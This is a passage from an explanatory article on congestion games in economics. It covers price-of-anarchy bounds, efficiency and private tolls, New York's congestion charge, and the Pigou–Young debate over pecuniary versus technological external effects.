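Researchers call this a smoothness proof. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, for any two states x and y, the costs each player would have after switching alone from x to their strategy in y sum to at most λC(y) + μC(x). If μ is below 1, the price of anarchy is then at most λ/(1 − μ). With affine costs, λ is 5/3 and μ is 1/3.

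The proof uses only the fact that, at equilibrium, players would not gain from one particular switch. It therefore also covers randomised equilibria, and players who keep changing strategies, as long as none of them would have done better on average by always using the same strategy. The drivers who overreact to yesterday's traffic do not meet this condition, because each would have had shorter trips on average by sticking to either route.

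The following game reaches the bound of 5/2. Three firms, arranged in a circle, each own a lathe and a press. Every machine takes as many hours per job as it has users. A firm can do its job on its own two machines, or on both other firms' presses and the next firm's lathe.

- If all three use their own machines, each job takes 1 + 1 = 2 hours, for a total of 6.
- If all three use the others' machines, each press has two users and each lathe has one. Each job takes 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 hours, for a total of 15.

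The second state is an equilibrium. If one firm alone went back to its own machines, it would be the third user of its press and the second user of its lathe, so its job would still take 5 hours.

When costs rise more steeply, the worst case with finitely many players is far higher. Sebastian Aland and colleagues calculated it exactly for polynomial costs, and for degree 4 it is about 268, compared with 2.15 in the continuum model. Roughgarden and Tardos show that the guarantee about twice the traffic also fails unless players are small enough and costs are not too steep.

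These figures depend on the size of the players. If each of the three firms were a crowd of small users, the only equilibrium loads would be the optimal ones, and the ratio would fall from 5/2 to 1. Uncertainty about who takes part can also lower the worst-case ratio. *Ordinary and Prophet Planning under Uncertainty in Bernoulli Congestion Games* (2019) shows that when each player takes part only with probability p, this ratio never falls as p rises.

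### The best equilibrium and the worst

The three firms are also in equilibrium when they use their own machines, which is the best state. The price of anarchy measures only the worst equilibrium. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium, and it shows how much would still be lost if someone could recommend an equilibrium to the players.

If costs are affine with no negative coefficients, Rosenthal's function R is always between half the total cost and the total cost. The state with the lowest R therefore has a total cost at most twice the lowest possible, and this state is an equilibrium. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias reduced the factor of two to 1.6 and gave an example where it is about 1.58. In the finite bridge example, the two equilibria have totals of 3,970.5 and 4,000 minutes, so even the better one is about 12% above the optimum.

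In the basic continuum model with costs that never fall as traffic grows, all equilibria have the same total cost. They can differ if roads have hard capacity limits. Correa and colleagues allow such limits and define an equilibrium as a state where nobody has a lower-cost route with room left on it. In one of their examples, the narrow roads in Braess's network can each carry only half the traffic. If half the drivers use both narrow roads and the link, they fill those roads, and the others must take a separate road at a cost of M. Raising M can make the total cost arbitrarily high, although another equilibrium has the lowest possible total. They prove that the best equilibrium still satisfies the bounds for networks without capacity limits, including 4/3 for affine costs.

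Hill, Collins and Brown study how likely the worst equilibria are in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (September 2026). They prove that in any finite game that reaches the worst-case ratio for its class, every player is indifferent between his equilibrium strategy and his strategy in the best state. Each of the three firms, for example, takes 5 hours either way. If using another firm's machines took even a minute longer, each firm would gain by returning to its own.

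Hill and colleagues also measure how strongly players prefer their equilibrium strategies. Their stability margin is the sum of what each player would lose by switching alone to their strategy in the best state, divided by the total cost. Earlier work had shown that a margin of S lowers the smoothness bound to λ/(1 − μ + S), as long as this is above 1. With affine costs, a margin of 10% lowers the bound from 2.5 to about 2.17. Hill and colleagues calculate tighter bounds for some classes of games and extend the method to games with tolls.

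They conclude that worst-case equilibria need fine-tuning and are likely to be rare, and that players might escape them by choosing at random among equally good strategies. This works for the three firms, because as soon as one returns to its own machines, each of the others can save two hours by doing the same. But some inefficient equilibria can persist even when players are indifferent. In the continuum version of the bridge example, all 60 bridge users are indifferent between the two routes, yet if some leave, the bridge gets faster and others take their place.

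### When nothing is lost

An equilibrium has the lowest total cost if drivers would choose the same routes after counting the delay they impose on others. Sandholm shows that this happens when all resources are equally sensitive to congestion, meaning that a 1% increase in load always raises every resource's cost by the same percentage, k. Each cost then has the form αxᵏ, where α can differ between resources, and the marginal social cost is always 1 + k times the user's own cost. The cheapest strategy for the individual is therefore also the cheapest for society. Beckmann's function is the total cost divided by 1 + k, so drivers who lower one also lower the other. If costs rise with use, every equilibrium has the lowest possible total cost.

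Suppose that the bridge takes n/2 minutes with n cars and the long road takes m/3 minutes with m cars. Forty drivers then cross the bridge, everyone travels for 20 minutes, and no other division of drivers gives a lower total travel time. The original example differs because it includes 10 and 40 minutes that do not depend on traffic. Since every real road takes some time even when empty, road networks rarely meet Sandholm's condition.

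Milchtaich's 2002 paper identifies the congestion costs for which players who each choose what is cheapest for themselves always produce the lowest total cost, whatever the fixed costs are. The model assumes that each player in a continuum chooses one resource and that marginal social costs rise with use. With three or more resources, congestion costs must be logarithmic, with the same base for every resource. If the congestion cost is k × ln x, its slope is k/x, so one more user adds x × k/x = k to the combined cost of the x existing users. Each player therefore imposes the same cost on others whichever resource he chooses. With only two resources, a few other cost functions also work.

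Milchtaich notes that one can read this as a negative result. Logarithmic costs rise more and more slowly, so the hundredth driver on a road would delay each of the others far less than the tenth did. In traffic, later drivers usually add more delay than earlier ones.

### Does the worst case say much about typical cases?

One objection to the price of anarchy is that it describes games that hardly ever occur. The bridge example shows how much the ratio can vary even on one network with fixed cost functions:

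| Drivers | Total minutes in equilibrium | Lowest possible total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 750 | 750 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 1,750 | 1,550 | 1.13 |
| 60 | 2,400 | 1,950 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 3,550 | 1.13 |
| 200 | 8,000 | 7,550 | 1.06 |

The ratio is highest when the bridge has just reached the most traffic it will carry. With fewer drivers there is little congestion, and with more drivers, most take the long road, where they delay nobody. *A sensitivity analysis for the price of anarchy in non-atomic congestion games* (2020) proves that the ratio varies continuously with the traffic and the cost functions, so a small enough error in either has only a small effect on the ratio.

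The short proof also gives a tighter bound for a network whose delays have been measured. If s is the share of total equilibrium travel time due to congestion, and the rest is the time the trips would take on empty roads, then with affine costs the ratio is at most 1/(1 − s/4). In the bridge example, s is 45%, and the formula gives 1.13, which is the actual ratio. If congestion makes up a third of travel time, the ratio is at most about 1.09 with affine costs, and about 1.22 if delay rises with the fourth power of the load. The loss is therefore usually well below the worst case on roads where most of the travel time is fixed.

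A low ratio can be misleading too. With 200 drivers it is only 1.06, but they still lose 450 minutes in total, the same as 100 drivers. The ratio is also calculated for fixed roads and a fixed number of trips, so it does not measure what a new bridge or fewer trips would save.

The worst-case bound is useful even without a map or a traffic count. A planner who knows only that delays are roughly affine can conclude that rerouting the same drivers over the same roads will not cut their total travel time by much more than a quarter.

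## Can a charge for use correct the outcome?

A toll can minimize total travel time if it charges each driver for the delay he causes the others. In the bridge example, the right toll is worth 15 minutes of a driver's time. It cuts the total from 4,000 minutes to 3,550, but no driver is better off until the revenue is returned.

### The efficiency toll

At the best division, with 30 drivers on the bridge, one more would delay each of them by half a minute, or 15 minutes in all. The efficiency toll equals this delay. For any resource e it is

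τₑ = xₑ* × cₑ′(xₑ*),

where xₑ* is the load at which total cost is lowest and cₑ′ is the slope of the cost function. With a toll of 15 minutes, crossing the bridge costs 10 + n/2 + 15, which equals the 40 minutes of the long road at n = 30. The long road needs no toll because its travel time never changes. Drivers pay in money, of course, so if a minute is worth 20 pence to them, the toll is £3.

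Beckmann and colleagues proposed such a toll for every congested road in a network. Under their rule, as quoted by Boyce and colleagues, each driver should pay a toll "equal to his contribution to the total cost of others".

This works on any network because, if an authority fixes the tolls at these values, the cost of a strategy plus its tolls equals its marginal social cost at the best loads. Beckmann and colleagues showed that, at those loads, the marginal social cost is the same for all the strategies a group uses and no lower for any other. No driver can therefore gain by switching, so the best division is an equilibrium.

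If costs never fall with use, every equilibrium under the same tolls has the same total travel time. The tolls only add a constant to each road's cost function, so Beckmann's function stays convex, and a road's load can differ between equilibria only where its cost is flat. The toll on such a road is zero, so toll revenue is also the same in every equilibrium.

### Who gains from the toll

In the bridge example, every driver still bears a cost of 40. Those on the bridge travel for 25 minutes and pay a toll equivalent to 15, and those on the long road travel for 40 minutes. The whole saving of 450 minutes goes to the authority that collects the toll. Each driver gains the equivalent of 4.5 minutes if the authority shares the money equally among them, but nothing if it spends the money on something they don't value.

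On other networks, drivers can gain even before they get any money back. In the Braess's paradox example with 4,000 drivers, everyone uses both narrow roads and the free link, and each trip takes 80 minutes. If the link has a toll worth 22.5 minutes, 500 drivers keep using it, which is the number that minimizes total travel time. Every driver then bears a cost of 67.5 minutes, including any toll.

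The formula gives different tolls for the same network, 22.5 minutes on each narrow road and nothing on the link. These lead to the same loads, but each driver bears a cost of 90, more than without tolls. When the number of trips is fixed, only the differences in toll between routes affect the loads, so an authority can choose among many sets of efficient tolls. Its choice determines how much drivers pay.

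### A private owner of the bridge

In 1920 Pigou suggested taxing the more crowded of two roads. Knight replied in *Some Fallacies in the Interpretation of Social Cost* (1924) that a private owner of that road would charge the right amount without government help.

If n drivers cross the bridge, the owner can charge each of them at most the time they save, 40 − (10 + n/2) = 30 − n/2 minutes. The revenue is 30n − n²/2, which is highest at n = 30, where the toll is 15 minutes.

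| Toll in minutes | Drivers on the bridge | Revenue in minutes | Total travel time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0 | 4,000 |
| 5 | 50 | 250 | 3,750 |
| 10 | 40 | 400 | 3,600 |
| 15 | 30 | 450 | 3,550 |
| 20 | 20 | 400 | 3,600 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 | 4,000 |

Whatever the toll, each of the 100 drivers bears a combined cost of 40 in toll and travel time, so revenue and total travel time always add up to 4,000. An owner who maximises revenue therefore also minimises total travel time.

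Knight suggested imagining that the road's owner hires the vehicles instead of charging them to use it, as McDonald (2013) recounts in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*. This owner would bear all the delay, so he would stop adding vehicles when the next one would delay the others by as much as it gained. Pigou dropped the two-road example from later editions of his book, though his dispute with Knight also concerned rising prices, which the next section covers.

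Knight's argument depends on the long road, which offers drivers an alternative at a fixed cost. Suppose the landslide closes it and, as before, q people want to cross if the trip costs them 90 − q/2 minutes. The owner can now charge 80 − q, and his revenue is highest with 40 drivers and a toll of 40. But the best number of trips is about 53, where the value of the last trip equals its marginal social cost of 10 + q. The efficiency toll is then about 27. The owner charges more than this because he has a monopoly.

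### Two owners who compete

Salant and Seegert (2015), in *Private Access Fees and Congestion*, found that competition between owners does not reliably solve this problem. When each owner controls one congested road and all owners set their tolls at the same time, the tolls are generally wrong.

Suppose an owner cuts his toll to attract drivers from the other road. As they leave, that road gets faster, which makes the rest less willing to follow. To attract one more driver, he must therefore cut his toll by the sum of the two roads' slopes, c₁′ + c₂′, and not just by his own. He loses that amount on each of his x₁ existing customers and gains one toll. At the toll that maximises revenue, the two are equal, so

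toll on road 1 = x₁ × (c₁′ + c₂′)

toll on road 2 = x₂ × (c₁′ + c₂′).

An efficiency toll on a road would count only the delay that an extra car adds on that road. For example, suppose the long road also gets congested and takes 40 + m/2 minutes with m cars, while the bridge still takes 10 + n/2 minutes with n cars.

| | No tolls | Efficiency tolls | Competing owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers on the bridge | 80 | 65 | 60 |
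| Drivers on the long road | 20 | 35 | 40 |
| Toll on the bridge | 0 | 32.5 | 60 |
| Toll on the long road | 0 | 17.5 | 40 |
| Cost to each driver, with toll | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| Total travel time in minutes | 5,000 | 4,775 | 4,800 |

The competing owners divert too many drivers from the bridge, but total travel time is only 25 minutes above the minimum. The larger effect is on drivers, who each bear a cost of 100, compared with 75 under efficiency tolls. In the published version of *Should Congestion Tolls be Set by the Government* (2018), Salant and Seegert prove that motorists are always worse off with private tolls than with government tolls if the private tolls are inefficient.

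If the two roads are identical, the owners charge the same toll and traffic splits evenly, which is efficient. Earlier critics of Knight had allowed a toll on only one of two congested roads, so they found inefficiency even when the roads were identical. Salant and Seegert thought this was an unfair test of Knight's idea.

They then add an alternative that never gets congested, such as a train. In the example, its effect depends on how long it takes:

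- If the train takes less than 75 minutes, some people use it, and both owners charge efficiency tolls. With a 60-minute train, the tolls are 25 and 10 minutes, 50 people take the bridge, 20 take the long road and 30 take the train.
- If it takes between 75 and 100 minutes, nobody uses it, but the owners cannot push a driver's cost above the train's. There are many equilibria. With an 82-minute train, the bridge may carry anything from 58 to 72 drivers, although only 65 is efficient.
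- If it takes more than 100 minutes, the owners ignore it.

An 82-minute train would therefore save each driver the equivalent of 18 minutes, even though nobody would ride it. Salant and Seegert suggest that governments could use such services to restrain private owners, which would require less information than calculating tolls. But the outcome may not be efficient. With 72 drivers on the bridge, total travel time is 4,824 minutes, more than it would be without the train.

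Competing owners' tolls also approach the efficient ones as the numbers of separately owned roads and drivers grow together. Drivers who leave one road then spread over so many others that they hardly slow any of them, so each owner faces something close to Knight's long road.

### When some roads stay free

Beckmann and colleagues recognised that charging on every congested road was impractical. They concluded that the best toll on a road is higher if congested free roads feed into it, and lower if free roads compete with it. In 1995 McDonald derived a formula for two roads, of which only one has a toll:

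toll = xₜcₜ′ + r × x_f c_f′.

Here, t is the toll road, f is the free road, and r is the change in the free road's load when one more driver uses the toll road. If the roads compete, r is negative. In the example with two congested roads and 100 drivers, everyone who leaves the bridge joins the long road, so r is −1 and the toll is 32.5 − 17.5 = 15. This toll alone keeps 65 drivers on the bridge, so leaving the long road free does no harm.

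If people can also stay at home, a toll on only one of the two roads can no longer both divide the traffic correctly and keep the right number of people off the roads. In McDonald's numerical examples, the best toll for that road was about 25% to 45% of what it would be if both roads had tolls.

### Drivers who value time differently

So far, a minute has been worth the same to everyone. Suppose instead that 20 drivers value a minute at 50 pence and the other 80 at 20 pence, and that the long road again always takes 40 minutes, as it did originally. Without a toll, any 60 of the 100 drivers may cross, and all 100 travel for 40 minutes.

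The total cost in money is lowest if only the 20 drivers with the higher value of time cross. The bridge then takes 20 minutes. One more driver would delay each of them by half a minute, at a total cost of £5, so the efficiency toll is £5. The 20 drivers pay it because crossing saves them £10 worth of time, while the other 80 stay away because crossing would save them only £4 worth.

The toll therefore makes 20 drivers better off, and the rest gain only if they get a share of the £100 in revenue. Any toll between £4 and £10 divides the drivers in the same way, and a private owner would charge £10 and keep the whole gain.

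A single toll can sort drivers in this way even if the authority cannot tell them apart, but the authority must know something about how they value their time to set the right toll. The right toll would be £3 if all 100 drivers valued a minute at 20 pence, and £7.50 if they all valued it at 50 pence.

### Charges that follow current use

An authority may also not know how many people want to travel, or how strongly they prefer a particular route or departure time, in which case it cannot calculate the best loads in advance. *Negative Externalities and Evolutionary Implementation* (Sandholm, 2004) proposes charges that depend on the current loads instead. To set them, the authority needs to know how traffic causes delay, but not what individual people prefer.

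On the bridge, the charge at load n would be n/2 minutes, or 30 at a load of 60 and 15 at a load of 30. Crossing then costs 10 + n, the marginal social cost, at every load. If every road charges this way, Beckmann's function becomes total cost, because the integral of c(z) + z × c′(z) from 0 to x is x × c(x). Drivers who gradually move to lower-cost routes therefore reduce total cost.

If people value the trip differently, the same argument applies to total benefit minus total cost. With the long road closed, people keep joining the bridge until the value of the last trip equals 10 + q. If q people want to travel when the cost is 90 − q/2, about 53 cross and the charge settles at about 27 minutes. If demand later rises to 100 − q/2, 60 cross and the charge rises to 30 minutes without anyone having to recalculate it.

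The charges can even create a potential function where none existed. In the earlier junction example, traffic on the main road delays the side road but not the other way round. With x cars on the main road and y on the side road, main-road drivers would pay x/2 for delaying each other and y/4 for delaying the side road, while side-road drivers would pay y/2. The costs including charges are then

main road: 10 + x + y/4

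side road: 10 + y + x/4.

The cross-effects are now equal, so the game has a potential. When the alternative is the 40-minute train, 24 cars use each road in equilibrium. Sandholm's own example is the choice of departure time, where early and late drivers also delay each other unequally.

Sandholm proves that a population facing these charges approaches an efficient state from any starting point, provided people adjust in much the way the earlier convergence result requires. Total delay cost must be a convex function of the loads, which excludes services that improve with use, such as the ferry. People can differ in how much they want to make a trip or avoid a bridge, but they must all put the same value on avoiding a given delay, so the scheme does not cover the drivers with different values of time.

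The result also assumes that drivers adjust gradually. If they react each day to the previous day's time and charge, the variable charge makes overshooting easier, because it doubles the rate at which the cost of the bridge rises with traffic. The swings then grow if more than two drivers switch per minute of difference between the routes, compared with more than four under a fixed toll of 15 minutes.

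### Planning with a forecast of traffic

In October 2026, Christodoulou and colleagues examined what an authority can achieve with a demand forecast that may be wrong. Before the traffic arrives, the authority must decide which resources to make slower or otherwise worse to use at certain loads. Researchers call such a plan a coordination mechanism. The delay it adds counts as a loss. The plan includes no tolls, which would only move money from one person to another.

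If the authority expects 100 drivers on the two congested roads from earlier, it could announce that it will close a lane whenever more than 65 cars are on the bridge. If the closure adds enough delay, the best division of drivers becomes an equilibrium, and the lane never has to close. But if 200 drivers come and the threat still limits the bridge to 65 cars, the other 135 take the long road, and total travel time is 17,275 minutes, compared with 15,000 if the authority had done nothing.

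Christodoulou and colleagues propose a mechanism that limits such losses. It applies to polynomial costs of degree d with no negative coefficients. A parameter β, between 1 and d + 1, represents the authority's confidence in the forecast. If the forecast is right, some equilibrium has a total cost of at most (d + 1)/β times the lowest possible. If it is wrong, some equilibrium still has a total cost of at most β(d + 1) times the lowest possible. With affine costs and full confidence, β is 2, so these factors are 1 and 4.

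They also prove that in general congestion games, a mechanism that makes every equilibrium optimal when the forecast is right cannot guarantee any limit on the loss when the forecast is wrong. In the continuum model, a mechanism that achieves the lowest total cost for a correct forecast can lose its entire benefit after an arbitrarily small error. They found a way to avoid this only for networks where all the traffic has the same origin and destination.

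A toll can be much less sensitive to the forecast. In the example with two congested roads, the 15-minute toll on the bridge is right for both 100 and 200 drivers. With 200 drivers, 115 cross the bridge under this toll. Christodoulou and colleagues cite earlier research on when a toll can work for any amount of traffic.

### New York's charge

New York City began charging vehicles to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street on 5 January 2025. The charge for a car with an electronic tag is $9 a day at peak times and 75% less overnight. Passengers pay $0.75 a trip in taxis and $1.50 in app-based cars. The revenue helps to finance public transport.

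The most detailed study is *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (2025) by Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues. They used Google Maps data to compare speeds in New York with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other cities used to estimate what speeds would have been without the charge. An early version, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, used Philadelphia, Boston, Chicago, Atlanta and Baltimore and found that speeds in the zone rose by 15% in the first two months, while the current estimate is 11%.

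Speeds also rose on roads outside the zone, especially those leading to it. The bridge example has no such effect, because drivers who leave the bridge join a road that never slows, and no other traffic shares the bridge. In New York, a driver who gives up a trip to Manhattan frees space on roads that people use for other trips. Cook and colleagues find that the gain on each of these unpriced trips is small, but there are so many of them that they account for most of the total benefit to drivers. According to Jalopnik's *Manhattan's Congestion Pricing Also Slashed Drive Times In The Suburbs*, the saving is 461,000 hours a week.

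The drivers who pay gain less. In the first two months, speeds on trips to the zone rose by about 8%, which saved roughly three minutes on an average 36-minute trip. Few people would pay $9 to save three minutes, so, as in the bridge example, most of those who pay probably need some benefit from the revenue to be better off. Cook and colleagues found similar increases in speed for trips from richer and poorer neighbourhoods, but that does not make the $9 equally easy to afford.

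Official counts also show less traffic. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs the scheme, reported in *Less Traffic, Better Transit* (2026) that 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year, a drop of 11%. The baseline is seasonally adjusted traffic from October 2023, according to a presentation published by the US Transportation Research Board, so this before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the charge from other changes. In November 2026 the agency put the reduction at 15% (Nessen, 2026, *Trump said congestion pricing would end NYC*).

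The reduction has lasted so far. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) uses the agency's camera counts to show that weekday entries from March to mid-September 2026 were 3.4% lower than a year earlier. But the measures of speed conflict. State figures show that speeds rose about 4% in 2025, while the city's measure for yellow taxis has fallen to 6.5 miles per hour, the lowest on record. Only the 11% estimate compares speeds with what they would have been without the charge.

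Taxis may be part of the explanation. Between those two periods, entries by cars, pickups and vans fell by 7%, while entries by taxis and app-based cars rose by 2%. An efficiency toll would charge the same for vehicles that cause the same delay, but the charge for one trip is several times as high for a private car as for a taxi. Ostrovsky and Yang (2025) argue that this makes the scheme relatively ineffective, because private cars are a minority of the traffic in the zone.

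These results support the theory that a charge changes drivers' behavior and can speed up traffic, but they do not show that $9 is the right amount. An efficiency toll depends on the load and on the slope of the cost function, so it would vary by road and by hour. In early 2025, traffic density changed by similar amounts on the Queensboro Bridge and in the Holland Tunnel, but speed changed by over five miles per hour more on the bridge, because delay there was more sensitive to traffic. Drivers on both routes pay the same peak charge to enter the zone, apart from a credit for tolls they already pay at some crossings.

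Faster traffic does not prove that total cost fell. A full account would subtract the value of the trips people gave up and add benefits to people who don't drive. For example, *Congestion Pricing and EMS Response Time* (Chikish, Colman and colleagues, 2026) compared areas near the pricing zone's boundary and found that emergency services reached patients faster, with little sign that traffic had moved to neighbouring areas.

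### London, Milan and Stockholm

London introduced its charge in 2003, almost fifty years after the economist Alan Walters proposed a special licence for driving in the centre between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. Cook and colleagues summarise studies that found less traffic, less pollution and fewer accidents in central London afterwards. Traffic also fell on free roads leading into the centre, but in Milan it increased on free roads that offered an alternative to driving through the centre. Beckmann and colleagues drew the same distinction between free roads that feed a toll road and those that compete with it. The effect outside a charging zone depends on the network, so New York's experience may not carry over to other cities.

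Experience with a charge can also change how people judge it. In Stockholm, 36% of residents supported the charge before it began, and 66% did a year later. In New York, support was 29% in December 2024, just before the charge began. In November 2026, the head of the city's transport agency said that even drivers had become more favourable. By then the federal government, which had tried to end the scheme, was offering $100 million to help other cities manage traffic, including with similar charges.

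## What changes when the cost rises because demand bids up a price?

A toll improves traffic on the bridge because when drivers delay each other, no one gains the time they lose. In a market, one more buyer can also raise the price for all the others, but the sellers receive the extra money. The equilibrium is the same in both cases. In the market, however, it can already be efficient, and a charge like the toll would then cause waste.

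### Firms that share inputs

Rosenthal's 1973 paper illustrates the model with road traffic and with production. In the production example, each firm chooses between several processes. Each process needs certain inputs, and the price of an input depends on how many firms want it. The inputs are the resources, the processes are the strategies, and the way an input's price depends on demand is its cost function.

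Suppose a bakery can use wheat flour or rye flour, and needs gas for its oven either way. If it switches from wheat to rye, rye may become more expensive and wheat cheaper, but the number of firms buying gas stays the same. Rosenthal's proof doesn't depend on why a cost rises, so a pure equilibrium exists here too and every improvement path ends. Beckmann's result for a continuum of players applies for the same reason.

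These results describe how firms respond to what they pay. To judge efficiency, we also need to know how much of each payment covers resources that production uses up.

### The bridge example as a market

Suppose that 100 small potteries each need one load of clay. Imported clay always costs £40 a load, both to supply and to buy. Local clay comes from many small pits, some easier to dig than others. The cheapest load costs its seller about £10 to supply, and each further load costs 50 pence more than the one before, so the nth load costs 10 + n/2 pounds. All buyers pay the same price, which has to cover the cost of the last load sold. When n loads are sold, the price of local clay is therefore 10 + n/2 pounds, the same formula as for the time on the bridge.

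Again, 60 potteries choose the local clay, 40 choose the imported substitute, and each pays £40, for a total of £4,000. But the 60 local loads cost their sellers only £25 each on average, or £1,500. Adding £1,600 for the imported clay brings the value of the resources used to £3,100. The other £900 is rent, which in economics means a seller's income above the cost of supply.

The figure of 3,100 is the minimum of Beckmann's function. On the bridge, that function understated total travel time because later drivers also slow earlier ones. In the clay pits, however, the sixtieth buyer does not make the first load harder to dig. The price of 10 + n/2 is the cost of supplying the nth load alone, so the integral gives the true cost of all the loads. The equilibrium minimises this integral and therefore uses the fewest resources possible.

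When a fifty-first pottery starts buying local clay, it pays £35.50 instead of £40, saving £4.50, and the resources used up fall by the same amount. The other 50 buyers each pay 50 pence more, but the sellers receive this extra £25. On the bridge, by contrast, nobody received the 25 minutes that the fifty-first driver added to the others' journeys.

A charge of 15 therefore has opposite effects in the two cases:

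| | No charge | Charge of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers on the bridge, or buyers of local clay | 60 | 30 |
| Total travel time in minutes | 4,000 | 3,550 |
| Payments to clay sellers in pounds | 4,000 | 3,550 |
| Rent to clay sellers in pounds | 900 | 225 |
| Resources used to supply clay in pounds | 3,100 | 3,325 |

The charge makes 30 potteries switch to imported clay, which costs £40 a load to supply. The local clay they give up would have cost £32.50 a load on average, so the switch wastes £7.50 a load, or £225 in total. Each pottery still pays £40. The sellers lose £675 in rent, but the authority collects only £450.

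The price of anarchy is exactly 1 when measured by the resources used up. Measured by payments alone, it would be 4,000/3,550, or 1.13, and the charge would appear to have saved £450. The ratio for resources stays at 1 for any combination of inputs, provided that each price equals the cost of supplying the last unit and never falls with use. Steeper costs then raise the sellers' rent without causing any waste in equilibrium.

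The potteries would choose the same 30 loads if they formed a buying group to minimise their joint spending. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis write that a correction for higher prices "merely mimics monopsony power", the power of a single buyer to hold a price down. The argument for leaving this market alone assumes that no buyer or seller is large enough to move the price. The next section drops this assumption.

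The same reasoning applies when demand varies. With the long road closed, the area between the demand curve and the bridge's cost curve was 3,200 minutes, twice what the 80 travellers gained. With 80 loads of clay at £50 each instead, the area would be £3,200. Buyers would gain £1,600 of it and sellers would receive the rest as rent, so the whole area would be a real benefit.

### A Braess's paradox that saves resources

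Braess's paradox also has a different meaning when demand bids up a price. In the earlier network, the roads can stand for inputs and the 4,000 drivers for firms. Two scarce inputs each cost x/100 pounds when x firms buy them, because the xth unit costs that much to supply. Two plentiful inputs always cost £45 each. Each firm can combine the first scarce input with the first plentiful one, or the second scarce input with the second plentiful one. Half the firms choose each process, and every firm pays £65.

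Then someone invents a process that needs only the two scarce inputs. All the firms adopt it, just as all the drivers took the new link, so the price of each scarce input rises to £40 and every firm pays £80.

| | Before the invention | After the invention |
|---|---|---|
| Payments by firms | £260,000 | £320,000 |
| Rent to sellers | £40,000 | £160,000 |
| Resources used up | £220,000 | £160,000 |

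The firms would be better off if they could all agree to give up the invention. But the new process saves £60,000 worth of resources, because the sellers gain £120,000 and the firms lose £60,000. In traffic, with the same numbers, each driver loses 15 minutes and no one gains.

### Pigou's claim and Young's objection

Economists first worked out this difference in a dispute about farming and industry. Alfred Marshall had suggested taxing goods whose cost rises with output and using the money to subsidise goods whose cost falls. Arthur Pigou, his successor at Cambridge, gave the idea a stronger basis in *Wealth and Welfare* (1912), where he claimed that competitive industries with rising costs produce too much.

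Pigou's argument used a curve showing how much an industry's total expenses rise with each further unit of output. In the clay example, total expenses for n local loads, including rent, are n × (10 + n/2) pounds, so they rise at a rate of 10 + n pounds per load. At 60 loads, one more load adds £70 to expenses, although the buyer could get imported clay for £40. By Pigou's reasoning, the industry should produce only 30 loads, where the rate is £40, and a tax could bring this about.

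In his review *Pigou's Wealth and Welfare*, Young (1913) objected that such a curve does not measure the cost to society. Of the £70, only £40 pays for digging the extra load. The other £30 is the extra 50 pence that buyers pay for each of the 60 loads they were already buying. Young's own example was wheat. When farmers grow more of it, the rent of wheat land rises, including land that was already producing. He wrote that these higher rents "merely represent transferences of purchasing power".

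Young traced the mistake to the word "resources". Pigou used it to mean the labour and capital that production uses up when he explained how to maximise national output, but the money businesses spend when he drew his curve. Young thought that using either meaning consistently would have led to a result closer to the traditional view that competition allocates resources well. He raised the objection with some hesitation, because the economist Francis Edgeworth had endorsed Pigou's results.

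### Pigou's reply and the two roads

Pigou repeated his claim, and the case for taxes and subsidies, in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). As McDonald recounts, he conceded Young's point about input prices but thought it mattered little in practice, because a single industry rarely changes those prices much. He argued that costs usually rise because a larger output forces producers to combine inputs in less efficient proportions, and that this extra cost is "real, not merely nominal".

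He was right that such a cost is real, but producers may already be paying for it. Suppose a district needs 100 loads of wheat and can import any amount at £40 a load. Its land is limited, so farming it more intensively takes more labour per load. If the district grows n loads, each takes labour worth 10 + n/2 pounds.

If anyone could farm the land without paying rent, farmers would keep arriving until each load took £40 worth of labour, at 60 loads. As in the bridge example, there would be too many farmers on the land. But if competing landowners rent the land to the highest bidders, the farmers grow 30 loads. Each load then takes £25 worth of labour and £15 in rent, and the rent has the same effect as the efficiency toll.

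Howard Ellis and William Fellner settled the dispute in 1943 by distinguishing three curves, for which they gave credit to Joan Robinson. For the wheat district, the curves are as follows:

| Curve | Pounds per load when the district grows n loads | Loads at which it reaches £40 | Resources used for all 100 loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average labour cost | 10 + n/2 | 60 | £4,000 |
| Labour cost of one more load | 10 + n | 30 | £3,550 |
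| Rise in total expenses, including rent | 10 + 2n | 15 | £3,662.50 |

Competition among farmers who pay rent leads to the middle curve, which gives the lowest resource cost. Pigou recommended the lowest curve in the table. A tax that moved the district to that curve would count the pressure on the land twice, in the rent and in the tax.

Pigou used his famous passage about two roads to try to refute the common opinion that taxing one industry but not another always makes people obtain what they want in a more costly way. A tax on the more crowded road can save trouble overall, but this doesn't support his claim about industries. Drivers pay nothing for space on a public road, so they follow the average curve, whereas farmers pay for their land, as drivers would pay the private owner in Knight's example.

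McDonald shows that Pigou did not intend to use the road to explain external effects (harm or benefit to others that the price does not include), though modern surveys often credit him with doing so. Pigou gave many examples of such harm in the same book, including London's smoke, but traffic was not among them.

In 1924 Pigou accepted that Young's criticism was "substantially valid" for long-period problems and that his own reply had been inadequate. For a time he kept a narrower claim, that a country can buy too much from abroad if its demand raises the rents of foreign landowners. If all the local clay in our example came from foreign sellers, the charge of £15 would save the buying country £450 but cost the sellers £675. Ellis and Fellner thought even this had little or no validity, and the claim does not appear in the fourth edition.

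The two-road example had already gone from the second edition. Transport economists revived it in the 1950s for the problem it actually fits.

### Real congestion costs and bid-up prices

A real congestion cost uses up time, materials or other resources, or makes something worse to use. Economists call it a technological external effect, even if it involves no technology in the everyday sense. When the cost rises because demand bids up a price, part of what buyers pay is a gain to sellers. Economists call this a pecuniary, or monetary, external effect.

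According to Mishan's *Reflections on Recent Developments in the Concept of External Effects* (1965), Jacob Viner suggested the word "pecuniary" for changes in an industry's costs that come from the prices of its inputs. Tibor Scitovsky contrasted it with "technological" in 1954. He later told Mishan that he had only wanted to separate various new meanings of "external economies" from the traditional one, and he agreed that economic analysis did not need a separate concept of pecuniary external economies.

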